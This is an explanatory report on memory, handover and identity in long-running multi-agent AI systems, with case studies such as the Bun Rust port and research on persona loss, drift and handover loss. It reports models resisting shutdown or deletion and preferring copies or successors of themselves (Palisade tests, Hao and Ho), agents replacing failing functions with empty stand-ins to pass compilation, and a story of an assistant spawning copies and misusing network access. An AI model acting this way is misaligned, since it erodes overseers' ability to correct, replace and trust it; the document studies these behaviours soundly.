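# Identity, Handover and Memory in Long-Running Multi-Agent Systems, and Who Controls the Shared Context

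## How AI agents keep working beyond one context window

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model can search, execute commands, edit files or send messages, then choose its next step based on the results. A multi-agent system puts several agents on one task. Companies now give these systems work that lasts for days or weeks, far longer than any single exchange with a model. Software and people keep the work coherent by passing along instructions, summaries, notes and lists of remaining tasks. Each agent acts on the text it receives, so whoever writes, shortens or selects that text influences what the agents decide. Passing work along this way also raises questions that come up in any office with staff turnover, such as whether a successor must keep its predecessor's promises, who may correct the records, and who is responsible for a bad decision.

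### Why a model keeps nothing between calls

A language model does not change while people use it. In each call, it receives a text, produces a continuation and retains neither.

Models handle text as tokens, fragments of words that software converts to numbers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines every model's *context window* as the most tokens the model can use in one call, input and output together. The *context* is the text the model receives in a call, including instructions, messages, notes, and tool results. The *harness* is the software that assembles this context, runs the tools, and starts or stops the model.

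Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explains the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls. The conversation's apparent memory comes from resending the earlier text each time.

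Resending the history with every call means sending far more tokens than the conversation contains. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, call number n carries 1,000 × n tokens, and a run of 100 steps sends about five million tokens for a conversation that is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers reduce the computation by caching. When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the computation for that part. Some services can also store the conversation so that an application sends only the newest message, though the model still needs the history as input every time. OpenAI offers such storage, but Codex doesn't use it, partly to support customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data.

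An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own context. Instances of the same model share their training but may each have a different context. One instance can use another's findings only if a person or a program puts them into its context.

### One long task, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a large accounting program to a new database, a job of several weeks.

At first, the harness keeps appending file contents, error messages and test results to the context, and the model's work gets worse well before the window is full. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this context rot in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The more tokens the context contains, the less accurately the model recalls information from it. This happens partly because the transformer, the design behind these models, relates every token to every other. A context of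 n tokens has n² such pairs, so one that is ten times as long has a hundred times as many. Anthropic reports that the decline is gradual and expects it to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

*Compaction* replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Developers can trigger it themselves or, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains, have it run automatically at a token threshold. The sample code in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets that threshold at 200,000 tokens. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and drops redundant tool output. The agent then resumes with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Codex once used a written summary too, but OpenAI's servers now send it a list that includes an encrypted item, which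 OpenAI describes as opaque and not intended for human readers. A supervisor of the database project could read and correct a written summary, but not the encrypted item. Both methods involve choosing what to keep before knowing which details the later work will need, and the losses can build up as one summary replaces another.

After a few days the session ends, perhaps because a machine restarts, and a new instance takes over with an empty context. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is to keep notes outside the context window. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder of files to create, read, edit and delete, and tells it to check there before doing anything else and to assume that its context could vanish at any moment. For software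 projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log, a feature checklist and a pointer to the start-up script. Later sessions read these files first and update the log at the end. They mark a feature complete only after testing it from end to end, because the next session will rely on the entry.

Such notes can be very exact. An instance of Claude playing a Pokémon video game recorded that it had spent 1,234 steps on training and gained 8 levels towards a target of 10. After each reset, it used notes like these to continue.

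A *handover* is the passing of unfinished work from one agent, instance or person to another. Engineers sometimes deliberately build handovers into a system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the resets had become unnecessary.

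By the second week, several parts of the database project can proceed in parallel. An *orchestrator*, an agent that divides the work and decides what to tell the others, writes a brief for each part and starts a *sub-agent* on it, usually with a fresh context. A sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens of code and logs and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This keeps the orchestrator's context small, but leaves it with only the summaries to work from. Each sub-agent has little information beyond its brief and what it finds itself.

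The results go into a store that the other agents and the supervisors can consult. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes how the company uses such stores in its security investigations. A Director agent runs each investigation and puts questions to specialist Expert agents, and a Critic agent reviews their findings. The Director keeps a journal of decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, and the software stamps each entry with the phase, round and time. Every agent receives the current journal in its prompt. The Critic adds a scored review and a timeline. These three documents carry over from one agent run to the next, but the message history does not. Slack deliberately limits what the agents share, reasoning that too much shared material encourages confirmation bias.

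The Critic scored slightly over a quarter of 170,000 findings below its threshold for "plausible", which suggests how much doubtful material would otherwise enter the store. However, the Critic is also a language model and can misjudge.

A *shared context* is the set of notes, records and messages that several agents or people use to make decisions. A basic version takes little software. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani thinks that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one data file, and that most of what Google and Anthropic sell beyond that is recovery, security and oversight at scale.

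### Four things called memory

Engineers use the word "memory" for at least four parts of such a system.

| | What it contains | What it is for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Everything the model receives in this call | Choosing the next step | One call, unless the harness sends it again |
| Checkpoint | The state of an unfinished workflow, such as a pending approval or a count of retries | Resuming after a crash or a pause | Usually until the workflow ends |
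| Persistent memory | Notes, facts and preferences outside the model | Informing later sessions | Until someone edits or deletes it |
| Record | The full log of messages, actions and results | Reconstructing what happened | As long as the operator keeps it |

Checkpoints and persistent memory are easy to confuse because both survive a restart. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), separates them by purpose, with checkpoints kept so the current run can resume and persistent memory kept to influence future work. In LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, checkpointers save the state of a single thread of work, and stores hold information for use across threads. In the database project, "waiting for permission to delete the old tables" belongs in a checkpoint. "The accounts team closes its books on the fifth" belongs in persistent memory because it will still be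 useful after the migration.

The *record* differs from both because nobody has selected or condensed it. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, it is an append-only log to which the harness adds events as they happen. The log is stored outside the harness and the context window, so if the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. The model can also retrieve part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. Compaction removes messages from the context, and Anthropic points out that they can be recovered only if the system has stored them. Slack's Critic depends on the same kind of access. It can fetch the exact input and output of any tool call that an Expert cites and check the Expert's finding against them.

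Real products combine these parts. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets several agents work on one store of persistent memory at the same time, and keeps an audit log of which agent and session each entry came from. *Shared memory* is persistent memory that more than one agent or person can read or write, and it needs access rules that a private notebook does not.

In their survey *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count notes, lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials and commitments among the things that persist. They stress that stored items can authorise an action as well as inform it. For instance, a saved credential may keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

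### Eleven days on Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in releasing memory, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects a large share of such mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner used instances of Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop that starts many instances, under one supervising engineer. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so the account comes from an interested party.

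Much of the preparation was writing shared context. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. A workflow then examined every field of every data structure and proposed how long its memory had to stay valid. Two instances reviewed each proposal, and the workflow saved the results in a table for other instances to consult. Sumner read both documents and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

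About two minutes into the full run, the instances began to overwrite each other's work. They shared a working folder, and one instance ran a command that set aside uncommitted changes, another ran the command that restored them, and a third command discarded them. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid all three commands. He later divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 instances on each. His general method was to correct the process that produced the code and leave the code itself to the instances. When they tried to get everything to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, he changed the reviewers' instructions.

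The split between author and reviewer also depended on what each had in its context. In the examples Sumner gives, the instance that wrote a piece of code had the original file, the plan and its own reasoning. The reviewer got only the changed lines and an instruction to assume they were wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled cleanly but would have released a block of memory while a library was still using it.

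The run used 5.9 billion tokens of uncached input, 72 billion of cached input and 690 million of output, and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Cached input is text that the servers had already processed for an earlier request, and it made up more than nine-tenths of what the instances read.

Sumner merged the result, a little over a million new lines, on 14 May, after the full test suite had passed on all six platforms. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, all now fixed. In one, the translated code contained a provisional size of 64, with a comment telling a successor that a later phase would supply the proper value. The provisional value was still in the merged version, and large projects ran into the limit.

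Bun's tests make over a million checks and, because they are written in TypeScript, worked unchanged on the new version. Few long tasks have such a thorough definition of success. The developer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any full public release, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version. The cost and the estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year come only from Sumner.

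### A supplier contract over six weeks

For example, a firm might use three AI agents to renew a supplier contract over six weeks. Agent A researches the current supplier and its competitors, Agent B negotiates price and terms, and Agent C makes the payments. A human manager approves the deal on the firm's behalf.

Each of the three agents works in sessions over the six weeks, and its harness compacts the history when it grows too long. The agents and the manager share one notes file. Agent A records prices and references, agent B records the state of the negotiations, agent C records the payments it has made, and the manager records any approvals and conditions. Each agent starts a new session by reading the file. The harness also keeps a separate record of every message and action.

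## What makes an agent the same agent

In the supplier example, "agent B" refers to a model, a series of sessions, a job description, a set of notes and a login. For most of the six weeks these stay together, and nobody has to say which of them is the agent. The firm separates them when it copies B, replaces its model, edits its notes or lets another agent use its login. If the supplier then asks whether it is still dealing with the negotiator that made last week's offer, the answer depends on which of the five the supplier means.

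### Five candidates

*Model weights* are the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how a model responds to a text. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, describe what would follow if an agent were its weights. Anything running the same weights would be the same agent, and the agent would end only when no copy of them was left. If A, B and C all used one model, they and every other customer's session on that model would be a single agent.

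A *running instance* is a much narrower definition of an agent. The instance ends when its process ends, even if the firm saves the context and loads it into a new process an hour later. On this view, a new agent negotiates the contract in every session.

The *role or persona* is the name, task, manner and limits that the standing instructions give the agent. If the role determines identity, any model that receives B's instructions would be B.

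*Memory* is what the agent keeps from earlier work. In the supplier example, A, B, C and the manager all read one notes file, so B's memory has to mean only the entries about B's own work. Otherwise, reading the same notes would make the manager part of agent B. Picking out those entries requires knowing who wrote each one.

An *account or credential* is the login, key or certificate that the agent uses in other systems. The bank that executes C's payments has little else to identify C by.

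### Four cases

Assume that the three agents use the same model and that B has its own login until the last case.

- **Copying.** The firm copies B, with its notes and login, so that one copy can negotiate with the current supplier and the other with a competitor. A week later, one copy has offered a two-year contract and the other has no record of the offer.
- **A new model.** The provider retires B's model. The firm switches to a newer one and keeps B's instructions, notes and login.
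- **An edit.** During one of B's sessions, a colleague changes its notes and raises the highest acceptable price from $40,000 to $46,000 a year.
- **A shared login.** To save a licence fee, the firm has B and C use one login.

| Candidate | The two copies of B | B before and after the new model | B before and after the edit | B and C on one login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Different | Same | Same |
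| Instance | Different | Different | Same until the session ends | Different |
| Role or persona | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Memory | Different, with a common past | Same | Partly the same | Different |
| Account | Same | Same | Same | Same |

No two candidates give the same answer in all four cases. Going by the account gives "same" every time, so none of these changes would appear in a log that lists only logins. In the shared-login case, a reader couldn't tell from such a log whether the negotiator or the payer had sent the money.

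The edit is the most troublesome case in practice because an agent can remain the same agent and still behave differently. Under almost every candidate criterion, the agent is the same after the edit, yet B may now overpay by $6,000 a year. The effect can last because later sessions build on what they read.

Copying is a problem for the view that memory makes an agent the same agent. Each copy starts with all of B's notes, so each has an equal claim to be B. But if both are B, they are also the same as each other, even though one has made an offer that the other has no record of. Philosophers call this fission. Derek Parfit, on whom Hao and Ho draw, concluded that what matters in such cases is continuity of memory and character, not identity. Similarly, the supplier can find out which copy has the record of the offer without deciding which one is the real B.

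### Thin and thick identity

Courts cannot leave the question open for long, because they have to decide whom to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* links an agent's action to a responsible human or organisation. The paper compares it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to tie transactions to identifiable people. *Thick identity* picks out one agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals. When a payment goes out from the login that B and C share, thin identity links the payment to the firm. Establishing thick identity would also require knowing whether B and C pursue one set of goals or two.

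Even thin identity can be hard to establish. In the story that opens their article, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and agents from several other companies join in. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the routing. People who fear liability also have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

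Arbel and colleagues argue in five steps that the law will still need thick identity, because it will have to impose sanctions on agents themselves.

1. AI agents make many decisions that no person reviews, and they pursue goals that nobody fully controls. Those goals come out of training, instructions, user requests and stored memories together.
2. The people behind an agent often cannot foresee or monitor its decisions at a reasonable cost. They may also be bankrupt, dead or outside the court's reach. Penalties on people alone will therefore leave some harm undeterred.
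3. A system that pursues goals adjusts to costs. If a sanction sets back its goals, for instance by taking away money or computing power, a competent agent will avoid the behaviour that triggers it, whether or not it is conscious.
4. A sanction deters only if it falls on the unit whose goals led to the harm.
5. To sanction agents effectively, the law must therefore draw boundaries that match their goals, which is what thick identity means.

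For the fourth step, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and hand Betty her assets before a court can seize them. A court has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and it can only tell which case it faces by looking at what the twins want. The two copies of B raise the same difficulty, since a fine on one copy's budget achieves little if both copies pursue the firm's total savings and can move money between their budgets.

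Other legal scholars think that thin identity is enough. According to Arbel and colleagues, Jack Balkin holds that the law does not treat AI agents as responsible, so the question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Maarten Herbosch adds that agents are still limited and need constant human consultation, a view that Arbel and colleagues consider out of date.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well owners can control their agents. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage, where it would be absurd if only Wal-Mart could be liable. But unlike Wal-Mart, which cannot rewrite its employees, the firm in the supplier example can change B's instructions overnight, lower B's spending limit or switch B off, and a fine gives the firm a strong reason to do so. Arbel and colleagues answer that technical correction depends on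 thick identity too. If a harmful goal comes from the model's weights, new instructions for B will leave that goal in place in every other agent that uses the model.

The claim that agents respond to sanctions also has a difficulty, which is that an agent must learn of a sanction for it to work. Arbel and colleagues grant this, though the language models in their online simulation do change their behaviour as legal payoffs shift. If nobody writes the fine into B's notes, its next session negotiates exactly as before, and anyone who can edit the notes can delete the record. Sanctions on agents look most promising for long-running systems that have their own budgets and that their owners cannot watch closely. B has a solvent owner and a manager who approves the deal, so thin identity would be enough for most disputes about B.

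An agent's boundaries are difficult to draw. An agent may receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new history, and Arbel and colleagues compare it to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. Continuity of goals and beliefs does not settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals, so observation alone may mislead. As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by people, in which every valid action carries a digital certificate.

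### Talking like a stable self

Thick identity assumes units that stay coherent over time. An agent can seem to do so just by describing itself consistently. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) distinguish talking like a stable self from being organised like one. Their paper addresses the debate about machine consciousness, but the distinction applies to any agent given instructions.

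They break an agent's identity into ingredients, such as its name, its role and a constraint. An ingredient is active at a given step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. A rule that sits in a memory file and never reaches the context is stored but inactive. They then look at short windows of consecutive steps and compute two scores:

- *Weak persistence* is the share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step, though not necessarily the same step.
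- *Strong persistence* is the share of windows that contain at least one step at which all the ingredients are active together.

The strong score cannot exceed the weak one, because ingredients that are active together at one step are also active somewhere in the window.

Suppose B's identity consists of its role as the firm's negotiator and its $40,000 price limit, and that over five steps its context looks like this:

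| Step | Role active | Price limit active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Yes |

There are four windows of two steps each: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Each ingredient is active at some point in every window, so weak persistence is 4/4 = 1. Both are active at the same step only in the two windows that include step 3, so strong persistence is 2/4 = 0.5. Perrier and Bennett give a more extreme case, in which one ingredient is active at even steps and the other at odd steps, so weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0. Such an agent could correctly state its role and its limit when asked about each in turn, but never make a decision with both active.

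Even the strong score can make an agent look better than it is. The window of steps 3 and 4 counts as a success because of step 3, but if B sends its offer at step 4, it sends it without the price limit. A firm that relies on the limit needs to check the call that sends the offer. In a one-step window the two scores are equal, and both measure only whether everything was present at that step.

When a search tool inserts long documents into an agent's limited context, they may push out part of the text that states the agent's role and constraints. If the context can never hold all the ingredients at once, strong persistence is zero, whatever the agent says about itself. Perrier and Bennett suggest pinning the essential instructions in place, or having the software block an action unless the required constraints are active.

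They also describe an agent that answers "I never store personal data" while its memory module writes whole conversations to disk. Reminding such an agent of its privacy policy changes what it says but leaves the module running. Under their formula for recovery, if four ingredients have changed and a prompt can restore only one, recovery cannot exceed a quarter.

Besides persistence and recovery, Perrier and Bennett define three measures. Identifiability compares the active ingredients with a reference version of the agent, continuity tracks how abruptly they change from step to step, and consistency measures how similar the agent's answers are when it is repeatedly asked the same question about identity. They report no scores for real agents and leave the measurements to future work.

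### The agent that lost its persona

An accident with a personal assistant provides some of the missing evidence. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, received an ordinary greeting from its user on the chat service Discord. It replied as though Paul were someone else and said it had no direct access to Discord. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reconstructs the incident.

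Paul lost its persona because the harness supplied the persona when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one check, the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between two turns, while all 21 messages of the history stayed in place. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the persona was worn away by repeated heartbeats, the automated prompts that the software regularly sent Paul to have it check for things to do. He tested this while keeping the persona in the system prompt and saw no failures in 46 attempts.

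This made it possible to remove the role and keep the memory. In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro supplied the persona either on every turn or only on the first. The first turn was followed by one to fifteen heartbeats and then the user's greeting. None of the 20 sessions with the persona on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 with it only on the first turn did. In the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as another party, failed to recognise the channel or answered the user with the code meant for heartbeats. One heartbeat was enough to produce these failures, and adding more did not raise the failure rate.

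The history still had some effect. When a conversation with many references to the persona replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 sessions lost the persona, even without the instructions. Restoring the instructions also brought Paul back in all ten sessions.

Some of the failures would have been easy to miss. When the greeting did not use the name Paul, all ten agents without the persona replied normally, but then identified themselves as Claude when asked whom the user was talking to. In a separate test, Fraile Navarro put the same question to agents that had gone back to normal conversation after the user corrected them. Only 1 of 18 still answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in the control group. He had revised the scoring scheme for those figures after coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

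Fraile Navarro distinguishes an identity represented in the context from one the agent enacts. This complicates Perrier and Bennett's proposal to check for some ingredients by searching the context for the right words. Such a search would have found Paul throughout the conversation history, but the text's position mattered as well as its presence, at least for the one model he tested.

For agent B, the equivalent would be a session that resumes with the full negotiation history but without the instruction that it acts for the buyer. Its messages might look normal for a while, and a supervisor reading only the conversation couldn't tell that the instruction was missing. This is a reason to log the complete input to each call.

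### Drift in long sessions

Fraile Navarro studied a persona that was no longer in the instructions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in manner during ordinary long working sessions. They collected 57 sessions (32 in Claude Code and 25 in Codex) from 29 volunteers. The longest had 2,484 user turns.

At various points in a session, the researchers copied the context, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy so that the question wouldn't influence the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. Drift is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. For instance, a model asked about its favourite programming language might say after the filler that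 it has no preferences, but after the real session that it prefers Python. The 25 questions covered the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and view of itself as a coder, and the main results use the five on coding.

In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organisations continued the same session, which ran to 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 points and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly at all, so the developer was a poor predictor of drift. The session was originally Claude's, so some of the drift in other companies' models may come from picking up Claude's manner. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

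Ding and colleagues found that drift was already present at the earliest point they measured across the 57 sessions, and that it declined slightly afterwards instead of building up over the hours. Compaction did not clear the drift, which changed by an average of only 0.03 points over 169 compactions. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated tasks produced about as much drift as the real history did, which suggests that drift is a general effect of reading agent work, not a character the model gradually acquires from its own experience.

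The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5. When four other judges also scored answers, they disagreed on the direction of the average drift but agreed that some models drifted more than others. Measures that need no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, showed the same kind of shift in the long session used for the main comparison.

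The drift appeared in tone and in the readiness to state preferences. Answers to direct questions about identity barely changed, so asking an agent who it is would not have revealed the drift. After the long session, the four Anthropic models in the main comparison more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction, and several other models wrote far longer answers. A reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual manner, though on other formatting tasks an equally long reminder with no reference to identity worked just as well. Nobody has yet tested whether such drift would lead a negotiator like B to concede more.

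### What a model takes "I" to mean

An agent's view of what it is can affect how it reacts to being copied or replaced. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown, and did so more often when told in the prompt that they were the only copy and would never run again.

Hao and Ho studied such effects by training models to hold different views of themselves. They made five variants of each of five openly available models. Each variant learned to identify with something different: its weights, its running instance, its model family (the whole line of past and future versions), its goal or its preferences. Each trained on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs about topics such as what the model is and when it would cease to exist. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish, a value judgement or an intention.

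They then gave the variants decisions about their own deployment. In one set of scenarios, a maintainer proposed to delete the model's weights, end its process, retire its family or replace its goal or preferences, and the model could approve or decline. On average, every variant became more likely to refuse the loss of whatever it had learned to identify with. Resistance did not rise in general, and most variants became more willing to give up other things. In further scenarios, Hao and Ho told the model about an identical deployment running elsewhere, or proposed to shut the model down and pass its work to another system.

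| "I" refers to | Change in refusing its loss (percentage points) | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running instance | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
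| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Variants trained to see themselves as their weights often refused to let anyone delete those weights outright, but mostly agreed if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Variants trained to see themselves as a running instance objected to both, since their process would end either way.

In one scenario, which is close to an everyday handover, the operator proposes to transfer the model's memories to another system and remove them from the original. Averaged over the five models, the running-instance variants refused 67% of the time, and the other four kinds of variant refused between 10% and 19% of the time. The untrained models refused 43% of the time on average, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, and one seldom gave a decision.

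Four of the five self-conceptions allow a model to exist in several places at once. Variants with those views approved an extra copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models, although the copy would not help with the task. When setting up a successor, the untrained models nearly always had it follow the operator, while variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time. Hao and Ho say this goes against the operator's instruction, but the scenario they print contains no such instruction and leaves the choice to the model. The result shows a preference about successors but is weaker evidence of disobedience.

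The models only chose between options in hypothetical situations. Hao and Ho ran the training once per variant and used a language model to identify most of the decisions. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent across five quite different models. Asking an agent cannot settle which candidate for identity is correct, since training on 1,200 short dialogues can change its answer. A firm that plans to regularly update or replace its agents has some reason to care which answer they have learned.

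### Which notion serves which purpose

*Predicting behaviour* requires knowing the model and everything in its context. Fraile Navarro changed only the instructions and got a different speaker from the same weights and history. In ContextEcho, the same history affected some models strongly and others hardly at all. A stable name is much less informative. *Synergy* (2026), a design for agents that work with strangers on an open network, bases reputation on lasting identity, so that others can use an agent's track record to decide whether to delegate to it. But if the firm gives B a new model and keeps the name, a different system earned B's record with suppliers, and they have no way of knowing unless the firm tells them.

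For *keeping promises*, role and memory matter most. The supplier wants whoever negotiates for the firm next week to know about this week's offer and have the authority to honour it. Changing the model need not prevent this, and a fresh agent with the full record can do it as well as the original. Copying the agent is a greater risk, because both copies of B have the promises made before the split, but neither has the other's later ones unless they record them in a file that both read. The firm should decide which copy may make offers before it starts the second one.

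For *assigning blame*, the account is the useful notion, provided that each agent has its own and the firm records who is responsible for it. Such an account gives thin identity and shows which agent sent a payment, as well as which firm. But if B overpays because a colleague raised the price limit in its notes, B's login leads to the wrong party, and finding the colleague requires a history of who changed the notes. Thick identity becomes necessary only if the law starts to penalise agents directly. None of the five candidates supplies it, because weights, instances, roles, memories and logins can all be shared or divided without regard to goals.

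## What knowledge survives a handover

When one of agent B's sessions ends, the next starts with whatever is in the notes file. A note can record a price or a date exactly, but what B has been learning about the supplier is harder to pass on, especially if B has not finished working it out. This is difficult to study on real tasks because nobody knows how much the departing agent understood. If its successor fails, the departing agent may have left something out of the note or may never have known it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes these two causes by using small artificial worlds whose complete rules are listed as facts.

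### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Each world is a short text program. The agent reads a screen, replies with one to five actions and reads the next screen, until it runs out of moves, breaks a rule that ends the attempt or reaches the goal. Liu calls each attempt a life. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, but a row of five marks shows its progress, and the score for a life is the highest mark the agent reaches.

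In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings by whether they are off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent makes three moves without completing the operation correctly, everything stops. The agent sees lamps change and lives end, and has to work out which of its actions caused each.

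A world has five to eight such facts, and its designer's note covers all of them in at most 300 characters. An agent can act on that note. deepseek-v4.1-flash, the model that scored lowest without help, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without it. Consecutive lives use different versions of a world, with the same rules but new layouts and starting values, so memorised moves are almost useless to a successor. Invented names keep the models from guessing the rules from their training.

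Liu compares six conditions. The first and last in the table are single lives, and the other four are sequences of eight lives. Notes are limited to 300 characters, and the "record" contains the screens and actions of earlier lives but not the agent's reasoning.

| Condition | What the player of a life receives | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | – |
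| Relay (R) | The previous note | The previous note and its own life |
| Compaction relay (C) | The previous note | The previous note, its own life and the record of all earlier lives |
| Record relay (F) | The record of all earlier lives | – |
| Memory (M) | One agent plays every life and keeps everything it has seen and said | – |
| Oracle (O) | The designer's note | – |

In Relay, the ordinary form of handover, each agent reads a note, does some work and writes a new note. Memory uses an agent that never has to hand over. Liu averages the scores from the last four lives because by then there has been time to learn.

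All six models scored lower in Relay than in Memory:

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Loss (M − R) | Loss as a share of what Memory gained over Solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 19% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 26% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 40% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 48% |
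| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 30% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 39% |

For four of the models, a chain of eight agents ended at about the level a single agent reached after four lives. For the other two, the chain ended at about the level a single agent reached after two and a half or three lives. The chains kept improving up to the last life, so the notes slowed learning but did not stop it.

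### Splitting the loss into three parts

Relay differs from Memory in three ways. A new agent plays each life, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each writer works from the previous note instead of from the original events. The two intermediate conditions change these one at a time. To get from M to R, Liu adds and subtracts F and C:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The intermediate scores cancel, so the equation always holds. What gives the parts a meaning is the design of the conditions:

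- **M − F is the cost of changing the agent.** In both conditions the player has every earlier screen and action, but only in Memory did the same agent live through them.
- **F − C is the cost of one compression.** The player receives a 300-character note instead of the record, though the writer of that note has read the whole record.
- **C − R is the cost of repeated compression.** The note has the same limit in both conditions, but in Relay its writer has seen only one life and the previous note.

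On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, it scored 4.24 in Memory, 4.29 in Record relay, 3.47 in Compaction relay and 1.65 in Relay, a total loss of 2.59 marks from Memory to Relay. Changing the agent raised the score by 0.05, one compression lowered it by 0.82, and repeated compression lowered it by a further 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss.

Liu ran the same comparison for two other models, each on its own ten worst worlds:

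| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

For gpt-5.6-terra, a single compression cost slightly more than repeated compression. It was worse at summarising even when it had the full record.

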